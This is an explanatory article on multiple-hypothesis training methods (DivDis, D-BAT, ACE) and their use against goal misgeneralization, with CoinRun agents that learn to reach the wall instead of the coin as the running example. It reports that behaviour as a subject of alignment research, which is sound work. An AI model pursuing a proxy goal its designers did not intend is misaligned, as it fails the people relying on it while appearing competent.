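# Extending multiple-hypothesis training from image classifiers to reward and goal learning in reinforcement learning

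## When two goals earn the same reward

Multiple-hypothesis training is a family of machine-learning methods for cases where more than one explanation fits the training data. Ordinary training produces a single model, and no person chooses which explanation it learns. A multiple-hypothesis method learns several candidates that all fit the data, then uses a little extra information, such as one answer from a person, to choose among them. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers. In 2023 the company Aligned AI applied one to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. The aim was to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers never intended.

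### Rewards, policies and levels

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes the basic setting as an agent interacting with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent's policy, a rule that maps states to actions, picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function turns the state and the action into a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a whole run. Many formulations discount late rewards, so that the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R is

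$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks whatever comes late. Training adjusts the policy to push this quantity up. The agent receives its rewards as bare numbers, with no statement of what they are for.

Many experiments use procedurally generated environments, in which a program builds each game level from random settings. An agent cannot get through thousands of such levels by memorizing moves, so it has to learn skills that transfer. One such environment is CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left, has to get past monsters and lava, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In the training levels that researchers use to study goal misgeneralization, the generator varies the platforms and monsters but always places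 the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" (the intended goal) and "reach the right-hand wall" (a proxy goal) therefore earn the same reward on every level. Agents trained on these levels tend to run past the coin when it is somewhere else.

### A formal definition

Aligned AI's paper on the game, *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), defines the failure by comparing policies. Let R be the true reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ a set of new ones. Write $\pi_R$ for a policy that maximizes the expected reward R in whichever of the two sets is in question, and read ≈ as "behaves nearly the same as". An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward function R′ such that

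$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}: \quad \pi \approx \pi_R \quad \text{and} \quad \pi \approx \pi_{R'}$$

$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}': \quad \pi \approx \pi_{R'} \quad \text{but} \quad \pi \not\approx \pi_R$$

During training, the agent's behavior is consistent with maximizing either R or R′, because maximizing either one leads to similar behavior. In the new environments, the two lead to different behavior, and the agent acts as if it is maximizing R′. In CoinRun, R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level.

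The two lines alone are too permissive. Almost any behaviour maximizes some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for any other. An agent that plays well in training and then gets helplessly stuck on new levels would pass the formal test with such an R′, though nobody would describe it as pursuing a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this case in prose, by requiring that the agent still act capably. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the earlier paper whose formalism they cite, includes the exclusion in the mathematics. Its test counts a low-reward path through the new environment only if that path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of "devices", meaning policies that nobody optimized for anything.

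Langosco and colleagues also name two preconditions for this failure. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Neither guarantees the failure. The goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn, and a proxy is often easier because it involves simpler features or is rewarded more often.

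### The same problem in pictures

The problem is easier to see in image classifiers. Suppose a classifier is trained to label photographs "husky" or "lion", and every husky stands on snow and every lion on dry brown grass. A classifier that looks at the animal scores perfectly, and so does one that checks whether the background is white or brown. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

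Holding back some of the photographs as a test set does not help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that if two functions both have almost no error on a distribution, their predictions on it are almost identical, so no sample from it can separate them. A photograph of a lion in snow would separate them, but the set has none.

The problem is worse when the labelled data contain fewer such exceptions. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this by the share of examples on which the spurious rule and the true rule give the same answer. With two classes, a share of 0.5 means the spurious rule has no predictive value, and a share of 1 is complete correlation. Values in between are incomplete correlation, where the usual remedies can work because engineers can find the few labelled lions in snow and give them more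 weight. Under complete correlation there are no such examples to reweight. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the correct generalization in that case "fundamentally underspecified" and list goal misgeneralization among the problems with this structure. Their method uses a second, unlabelled set that includes examples on which the candidate features disagree. The share of such examples in that set is called the mix rate.

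### Why more of the same data does not help

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, state flatly that more data from the same distribution cannot cure a reliance on spurious correlations. For complete correlation, a formula from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes the reason visible. They model learning as compression. An ideal learner picks the model p with the smallest total of

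$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the model wastes in encoding the labels, compared with the true distribution.

Suppose the colour rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, the animal rule takes 21,000, and the animal rule wastes nothing. If lions appear in snow often enough for the colour rule to waste half a bit per photograph, the animal rule has the lower total after 40,000 photographs. If the colour rule wastes only a twentieth of a bit per photograph, this takes 400,000. With complete correlation, the colour rule also wastes nothing, so the term containing N is zero for both rules and the colour rule's total stays 20,000 bits lower regardless of the number of photographs.

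The formula describes an idealized learner choosing between rules that share no features, but real networks follow it fairly well. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of coloured digits and varied how predictive and how complex the competing features were. The dataset size at which the networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size.

In reinforcement learning, the argument concerns levels instead of photographs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such a level never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. The paper assumes that training comes within some margin ε of the best possible return, and proves that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some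 policy within that margin pursues the proxy in every level. In CoinRun's training levels that share is zero, so the condition holds even for ε = 0, and even perfect optimization would not rule out the proxy.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour an adversary that keeps steering training towards levels where the agent falls far short of the optimum. This works only if some training levels distinguish between the goals and the reward signal in those levels is trustworthy. Aligned AI took on a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can visit levels where the coin has been moved but receives no reward there.

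### Why a second network may learn the same thing

Training several models and checking whether they differ may not reveal an ambiguity, because gradient training tends to settle on the simplest feature that fits. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this tendency, called simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to predict the label, and a network given only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet four standard architectures trained on the whole images relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the vehicle halves at random hardly changed their outputs.

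In their synthetic data, small networks relied on a simple feature that gave 95% accuracy and ignored others that gave 100%, even though the training set was large enough to learn those others in isolation. So a few exceptions in the labelled data don't guarantee that a network will stop relying on the simple feature, even if the compression formula predicts that it will for a large enough N.

Ordinary ensembles have the same problem. Their networks are trained separately from different random starting points, but each has the same bias. Shah and colleagues found that such ensembles still relied only on the simplest feature. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) assumes this result and therefore leaves ordinary ensembles out of its comparison on completely correlated datasets.

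The hedge in "may learn the same proxy" is still warranted, because D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines identical except for the random seed can produce predictors with different shortcuts. The two findings are compatible if the gap in simplicity matters. A digit is far easier to learn than a truck, but when two features are closer in difficulty, the seed would have more influence over which one is learned. The bias toward the simpler feature may also be avoidable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same digit-and-vehicle images and reports a way to obtain networks that attend to the vehicle, using the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its features. Still, changing only the random seed is not a reliable way to produce both a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker.

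A single network with several heads is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute. The heads share the lower layers, which turn the image into features, and each head is an output layer that makes its own prediction. If every head trains only on the labels, nothing makes them differ, and they can all learn to rely on the background colour. The classifier methods therefore add a penalty for agreement on unlabelled images.

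### From classifiers to CoinRun

Stuart Armstrong, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher who later worked at Aligned AI, proposed doing the same for rewards. His project was to build an algorithm that would generate several simple reward functions that each explained the initial CoinRun data, including "reach the coin". The method had to work beyond CoinRun. His motivating case was an agent that learns from videos of happy people. Its reward fits "make people happy" and "make more videos like these" equally well, and the agent can choose the first only if it is among the candidates. Armstrong also wanted the functions to be independent of one another, and listed a general definition of independence as an open problem.

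On 3 December 2021, Stuart Armstrong (2021) asked for prior work in a LessWrong post, *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, offering $100 for the best reference and $50 for the first relevant one. He ruled out Bayesian methods that start from a ready-made list of reward functions and eliminate those that do not fit, as well as methods that are given "coin" and "right-hand side" as named features. He wanted a neural network that would produce both rewards from the game data alone.

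Oliver Daniels won the larger prize for a comment citing *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a system that trains an ensemble of reward models and collects more human feedback when they disagree. Daniels doubted that this would be enough. A coin model and a wall model predict the same reward on every training level, so comparing their predictions there would reveal no disagreement. He suggested comparing the networks' internal representations instead. An Oliver Daniels-Koch co-wrote the 2023 CoinRun paper, which reports that its authors knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning.

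Armstrong's group began with image classification. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained that it was not especially relevant in itself, but that the theory had reached a point where it needed practical results, and that an extension to reinforcement learning was under way. The practical work had already taught him that the hypotheses depend on the unlabelled data. In one example, the labelled images show one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier can use hundreds, because each curve of each zero also predicts the label. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one narrow these down by showing that the top and bottom digits can differ. Unlabelled images that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another would have picked out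 different features. Unlabelled images also answer Daniels's objection, because predictions that agree on every labelled example can differ on the unlabelled ones.

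## Image classifiers trained to disagree: DivDis, D-BAT and ACE

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE each train multiple heads or models with a two-part loss. One part makes every head or model fit the labels, and the other penalizes agreement on unlabelled images. The methods define agreement differently, and the definition determines which unlabelled sets suit each method.

### DivDis: independent heads

Lee and colleagues' DivDis trains one network with several heads. Its loss has three terms. The first is cross-entropy on the labelled images, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the correct label. For a photograph of a lion, a head that gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

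The obvious way to make the heads differ would be to reward them for giving opposite answers on the unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues reject this, because anyone can take a classifier and reverse its output on those images. The original and the reversed copy then disagree everywhere while relying on the same feature. DivDis instead makes the heads statistically independent, so that one head's answer for an unlabelled image gives no information about another's. The second term penalizes the mutual information between each pair of heads:

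$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of head i, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads predicted independently.

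Suppose two heads each answer "husky" for half of 100 unlabelled photographs. If each of the four combinations of answers occurs 25 times, the mutual information is zero. If the heads always give the same answer or always give opposite answers, it is at its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, because either head's answer reveals the other's.

A head could also bring the mutual information to zero by answering "lion" for every unlabelled image, because a constant answer carries no information about anything. The third term prevents this by keeping each head's overall share of answers close to a chosen distribution p(y), for which engineers can use the label frequencies in the labelled set:

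$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

The full loss adds up each head's cross-entropy, the mutual information between each pair of heads, and each head's balance term. Separate weights set the strength of the mutual-information and balance terms. A training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

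Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a toy problem whose inputs were points in a square. The labelled points came from two opposite quadrants, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the classes perfectly. For about the first 100 steps, the two heads had similar boundaries. Then the mutual information fell and the boundaries diverged, until one head relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical.

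Their main test on photographs used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 240 of the 4,795 standard training images, the bird doesn't match its background. Lee and colleagues removed these to create a completely correlated version, Waterbirds-CC, and measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 7.0%, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. DivDis reached 82.4%, or 77.5% without the balance term. Giving the ordinary ensemble the same help in choosing its better member raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came almost entirely from training the heads to disagree.

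This test used the original validation set as its unlabelled images. Half the birds of each kind in that set appear on the "wrong" background, so the kind of bird is independent of the background, as assumed in the mutual-information term.

DivDis did less well when there were more than two features to find. In one test, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a small photograph, and all four parts predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for each part reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits, 75.1% on the house numbers, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photographs, where guessing gives 50%. The photographs were hard to classify, with an upper bound of 68.7%, but DivDis achieved little of the possible improvement over guessing.

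Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a shortcut that occurs naturally in a collection of chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. DivDis raised this probability from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for those with one. These changes are in the expected direction, but the effect is much smaller than on Waterbirds-CC.

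### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, is the method of *Agree to Disagree*. It trains whole models in turn, where DivDis trains several heads together. The first model learns from the labels in the ordinary way and usually picks up the simplest feature. The second has to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled images. For an unlabelled image x and two classes, the penalty is

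$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1, h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give "lion" a probability of 0.9, it is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives "lion" only 0.1, it rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A weight α sets how much this counts against fitting the labels.

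The true labels of the unlabelled images are unknown, but the true rule must be one of those that fit the labelled data. In the worst case, it is the one that disagrees most with the first model on the unlabelled images, so that disagreement is an upper limit on how wrong the first model could be there. D-BAT therefore tries to find this rule and keeps it as the second hypothesis.

The paper proves that this works in a small setting. Colour and shape both equal the label in all the labelled data, the first model has learned colour, and the unlabelled set contains only cases in which colour and shape conflict. The second model has to follow shape to fit the labels and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled case. The proof makes no assumption about which feature is simpler.

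Results on harder data were mixed. On digits whose colour always matched their shape in training, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy when the colours became random, while the better of two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. Shah and colleagues had studied simplicity bias using images of a digit above a vehicle. On these images, ordinary training reached 50.0%, no better than guessing, and D-BAT reached 73.3%. D-BAT's accuracy dropped to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed digits above frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks.

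Training both models at once was less stable, and neither model tended to learn the simplest hypothesis. That would be a problem for multiple-hypothesis training, since the simple feature is sometimes the intended one.

*Agree to Disagree* also describes how the second model can disagree with the first without learning a new feature. If it is easier to tell that an image comes from the unlabelled set than to learn a new feature, the second model can use the first model's feature on labelled images and reverse its answer on unlabelled ones. Large networks learn shortcuts like this more easily, which is one reason the best value of α varied between experiments, from 1 down to a millionth.

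### The mix rate decides what counts as agreement

Lee and colleagues see exact opposition between two heads as a sign that they may share a feature, whereas D-BAT aims for it. *Agree to Disagree* even argues that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because two models that always contradict each other have maximum mutual information and so count as not diverse at all. It demonstrates the problem on nearly the same square of points that Lee and colleagues used, where minimizing mutual information produced a diagonal line instead of the correct vertical one.

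However, the demonstration in *Agree to Disagree* changed the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues drew their unlabelled points from all four quadrants, so the vertical and horizontal rules disagreed on half of them. *Agree to Disagree* drew them only from the two quadrants where the rules conflict. The mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate features disagree, was therefore 0.5 for Lee and colleagues and 1 for *Agree to Disagree*. The correct pair of rules are opposites at a mix rate of 1 and independent at a mix rate of 0.5 with balanced classes.

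*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves this for the same kind of square. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the correct line, while a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another finds a line halfway between the two rules. At 0.5, that version of DivDis finds the correct line and D-BAT's line rotates too far. In the paper's experiments on real images, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from a method's best rate.

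DivDis and D-BAT both have trouble when the mix rate is low, meaning that few unlabelled examples have conflicting features. Suppose that half of 1,000 unlabelled photographs show huskies, half have a white background, and the animal and background conflict in only 100. A head that classified the animal perfectly and one that classified the background perfectly would agree on the other 900. Their mutual information would be 0.37 nats, so DivDis would penalize the correct answer. To bring it to zero while each assigning half the photographs to each class, the heads would have to disagree on 500, which is 400 more than they should. D-BAT would push for disagreement on all 1,000.

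The 0.5 figure for DivDis also depends on balanced classes. If 80% of the animals are huskies and 80% of the backgrounds are white, independent features conflict on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the photographs, and the best mix rate for DivDis is 0.32.

Anyone who uses either method is therefore making an assumption about unlabelled photographs. In many applications the mix rate is probably low, because conflicting cases are unusual, which is why the correlation arose.

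### HappyFaces

In 2022 Aligned AI published the HappyFaces benchmark to encourage work on low mix rates. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which images conflict.

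Which classifier is right depends on whether the designers wanted to recognize emotions or read text, and the labels fit both. If the algorithm has learned both classifiers, it can request a human label for one smiling face marked "SAD" to determine which task was intended.

The validation set has equal numbers of the four combinations, and the score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. A score of 0.75 is easy to get. If both classifiers read the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, which averages 0.75. Two classifiers that classify the matching images correctly and guess on the conflicting ones also score 0.75.

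Aligned AI set two targets. The first was the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the second was the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance gives 1. Its own methods, unpublished at the time, reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 on the average. It compared them with DivDis, which tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. The benchmark stops at 30%, which favours a method tuned for rare conflicts, but rare conflicts were the problem Aligned AI wanted people to solve. Its eventual aim was a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single image.

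One reader objected that HappyFaces is a clustering task, and so is not about generalizing to new situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups without using the labels. It could then identify which two groups also appear in the labelled set, and combine the four groups into classifiers in the two possible ways. The reader did not expect this to win, because the grouping step ignores the information the labels give about two of the groups. They suggested a kind of clustering that would use that information.

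This point has some merit, because the approach needs the unlabelled images to fall into groups that match the features people care about. Daniels and colleagues' later description of ACE makes that assumption explicit. But faces also differ in age, pose and lighting, and a clustering algorithm without labels could just as well sort them by those. The labels narrow the search to features that predict "happy" or "sad". As the reader also pointed out, two classifiers may be too few if the four natural groups do not appear.

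Another exchange concerned the use of outside knowledge. A participant could crop each image and train one classifier on the word and another on the face. This would be cheating on the benchmark, since the method is supposed to discover the features itself. The same reader noted that a customer buying a safety product would want the engineers to build in whatever they knew. Aligned AI agreed, and described the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that would alert engineers when features that used to match stop matching in a deployed system.

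### ACE: disagreement on selected images

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, drops the requirement that heads disagree across the whole unlabelled set. Daniels and colleagues observe that two heads with different random starting points already differ slightly on some images. ACE trains the heads to differ more confidently only on the images where they differ most.

The engineer first chooses a lower bound on the mix rate, written $\bar{r}$. Two heads can disagree in two ways, husky–lion or lion–husky, and by default ACE divides the bound equally between them. Training then repeats four steps:

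1. Both heads learn the labelled images with the usual loss.
2. For each unlabelled image, ACE multiplies the probability that one head gives to "husky" by the probability that the other gives to "lion", and does the same the other way round.
3. For each kind of disagreement, it selects the k images with the highest products, where k is that kind's share of the bound times the number of unlabelled images.
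4. It treats the disagreement as if it were a label. On images selected as husky–lion, it trains one head to answer "husky" and the other to answer "lion".

With ℓ for the cross-entropy loss and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two heads, the unlabelled part of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{Top}(0,1)} \big[\ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{Top}(1,0)} \big[\ell(1 \mid x_j, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_j, \theta_2)\big]$$

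Suppose one head gives "lion" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph and the other gives it 0.4. The product for lion–husky is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a photograph on which both heads give "lion" 0.9, the product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. ACE would select the first photograph and push the two heads' probabilities for "lion" towards 1 and 0. The selection changes as the heads change. The bound rises gradually from zero during training, so ACE selects few images early on, when the heads differ mostly by chance.

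Pushing for confident answers also moves the boundary into the gaps between groups of similar images, because a boundary that runs through a dense group leaves many predictions uncertain. If human concepts divide the images along the same gaps, the heads should learn recognizable features rather than blends of two. HappyFaces' critic had this assumption in mind, and ACE will do badly on data where it is false. DivDis has no pressure to put boundaries in the gaps.

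Daniels and colleagues compare the methods by asking whether the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss. With D-BAT it does only at a mix rate of 1, and with DivDis only at the mix rate where the two features are independent. With ACE it does whenever the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for success. Training on the labels alone also meets it, because the correct pair fits the labels perfectly, but a pair of identical background classifiers fits them perfectly too.

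The proof also treats the whole unlabelled set as one batch, whereas training uses small batches. In the image experiments a batch held 64 unlabelled images, so a bound of 0.1 selects three images for each kind of disagreement. Even if the true mix rate is exactly 0.1 and split evenly between the kinds, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three images of a given kind. In those batches ACE pushes the heads apart on at least one image where they should agree.

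### When the bound is too high

A bound above the true mix rate causes the same problem throughout training. With 1,000 unlabelled photographs and a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 and trains the heads to disagree on all of them. If the animal and the background conflict in only 40, at least 60 of the selected photographs are ordinary huskies on snow or lions on grass, and the loss trains one head to give the wrong answer for each. That head must then learn to distinguish these photographs from the identical-looking ones in the labelled set, using a feature that nobody wanted it to learn.

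An uneven split can do similar harm even if the total is right. If 90 of the photographs show huskies on grass and 10 show lions in snow, the bound of 0.1 holds overall. By default, ACE still takes 50 of each kind, so 40 of the 50 it takes as lions in snow are false disagreements. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a variant that ranks both kinds together and takes the 100 highest products, which they needed for the realistic datasets. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the labelled set consists of blond women and dark-haired men. At the dataset's usual mix rate, one kind of exception accounts for 49% of the unlabelled images and the other for 1%.

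A bound that is too low does not train the heads to give false answers, but it wastes information. If all 1,000 photographs conflict and the bound is 0.1, then at any one time 900 of them contribute nothing to separating the heads.

### The 2025 comparison

Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six completely correlated datasets. Three were simple and balanced: points on a grid, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The other three were Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a classifier has to detect contradictions and can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. The researchers set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran every configuration with three random seeds. They ran ACE with two bounds, 0.1 and 0.5. The score was the average accuracy on the intended feature and the spurious one, relative to ordinary training.

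The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both did worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates, although gradually raising the bound lessened this problem.

In theory ACE works for any mix rate above its bound, but in practice the bound also had to be fairly close to the actual rate. The version with a bound of 0.1 lost accuracy as the mix rate rose, even though its assumption held at every rate tested. ACE's assumption can be adjusted, unlike the fixed ones in DivDis and D-BAT, but an engineer still has to know the mix rate to set it well.

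The researchers used the true test labels to choose which head to score on each feature. The comparison therefore measures whether the heads include the right hypotheses, but not how much work it takes to identify them.

They also ran the methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the labelled images break the correlation. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last three rows, the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels.

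| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |
| Background | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| Bird, worst group | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| Bird | – | 89.6 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 1.4 | 87.9 ± 0.7 | 92.5 ± 0.9 |
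| Background | – | 91.8 ± 0.7 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 89.7 ± 2.6 | 94.8 ± 0.5 |
| Bird, worst group | – | 50.3 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.2 | 54.3 ± 8.8 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 is only slightly ahead of DivDis on birds, and the difference is within the spread between runs. It is clearly ahead on backgrounds, with 90.7% against 72.9%. The background result matters little to someone who only wants a bird classifier, but it matters more for multiple-hypothesis training, which is supposed to produce both candidates without knowing which one people will choose.

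The low figures for the older methods need some caution, because *Agree to Disagree* reports 88.7% for D-BAT on standard Waterbirds, where Daniels and colleagues obtained 60.2% with a spread of 19 points. Their figure for ordinary training is close to the one in the earlier paper, so the dataset is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that D-BAT needs its first model to learn one clean feature, and that on Waterbirds the first model learns a mixture of bird and background, which leaves the second model no single feature to contradict. D-BAT reaches 89.6% when given background labels, which supports this explanation.

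Tuning may be another reason. *Agree to Disagree* used a penalty weight of 0.0001 on this dataset, and Daniels and colleagues used 0.15. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, but the gap is large. DivDis shows a similar discrepancy. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% or 85.6% on the worst group, depending on how they tuned it, both above ACE's 70.9%. They tuned it with labelled images from the new distribution, which Daniels and colleagues ruled out. The table compares the methods under one strict set of rules, and a different set might change the order.

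### Tuning without the answers

The strict rules address the problem that, when the correlation is complete, accuracy on held-out labelled images cannot show whether the heads have separated. Lee and colleagues had found that labelled accuracy was a good guide for tuning DivDis, but they tested this on standard Waterbirds, where some images break the correlation. In the completely correlated tests, Daniels and colleagues found no relation between DivDis's loss on labelled images and its error on test images.

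They used the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled images instead. For ACE, this loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it worked only at mix rates close to those the two methods assume, because at other mix rates a lower loss can mean more false disagreement.

An engineer can use the same loss to choose ACE's bound by training with a series of bounds and measuring the loss on held-out images. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise as ACE runs out of real conflicts. This signal was very strong on the synthetic images and moderate on the real ones. Daniels and colleagues list choosing the bound as one of the method's two basic limitations. The procedure takes many training runs, and they set the cutoff for "too much loss" by looking at the true mix rates and test results, which a real user would not have.

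The other limitation is that heads can disagree over irrelevant features. The loss does not require the second hypothesis to be one a person would recognize. If some of the unlabelled huskies face left and a head can fit the labels without using direction, it may classify left-facing huskies as lions and still do well on the labelled set. The same problem occurs in D-BAT when a head learns to detect unlabelled images. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal representations of the labelled and unlabelled images, but they did not test this.

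Both limitations are likely to matter more with larger and messier data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) found that DivDis and D-BAT added little diversity on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on language models that had to detect tampered measurements, with encouraging results.

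### How many labels it takes to choose a head

Once the heads differ, somebody has to choose one, and Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do it. A person can label the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, or label a random sample. The third way needs no new labels, because software can highlight the parts of an image that influenced each head, and a person can then see that one head relies on the digit and another on the vehicle.

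For random labels, they prove a bound. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best, and δ the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. The number of labels that suffices is

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average over a random sample is far from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error. The inequality bounds the probability that a given head's measured error falls outside this margin, and adding the bounds for all N heads gives at most $2N e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

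With two heads, a difference of Δ = 0.3 between them and a 5% chance of error, the number of labels required is 2 × (1.386 + 2.996) / 0.09, or about 98. Increasing the number of heads, N, to 20 raises this only to 149, because N appears only inside a logarithm. The difference between the heads matters far more, and reducing Δ to 0.1 with two heads raises the requirement to 877 labels.

Δ is closely related to the mix rate. If one head perfectly follows the animal and the other the background, the background head is wrong exactly where animal and background conflict, so Δ equals the mix rate. When the mix rate is low, random labelling therefore requires many labels, and the heads are also hard to train.

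The bound is pessimistic in this ideal case, though. With two perfect heads, labeling one conflicting image is enough to identify the wrong one. At a mix rate of 0.3, nine random labels have a 95% chance of including such an image, and at 0.1 it takes 29. The formula gives larger numbers because it allows for both heads making mistakes, which makes a single label weak evidence.

Labelling the images on which the heads disagree most requires far fewer labels, because it skips the images on which they agree. The bound assumes a random sample, so it does not cover this strategy. On the images of digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues found that one label chosen this way was enough to pick the better head, while random labelling worked with 32. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with four labels outperformed two other methods that used 128 labels to retrain a network.

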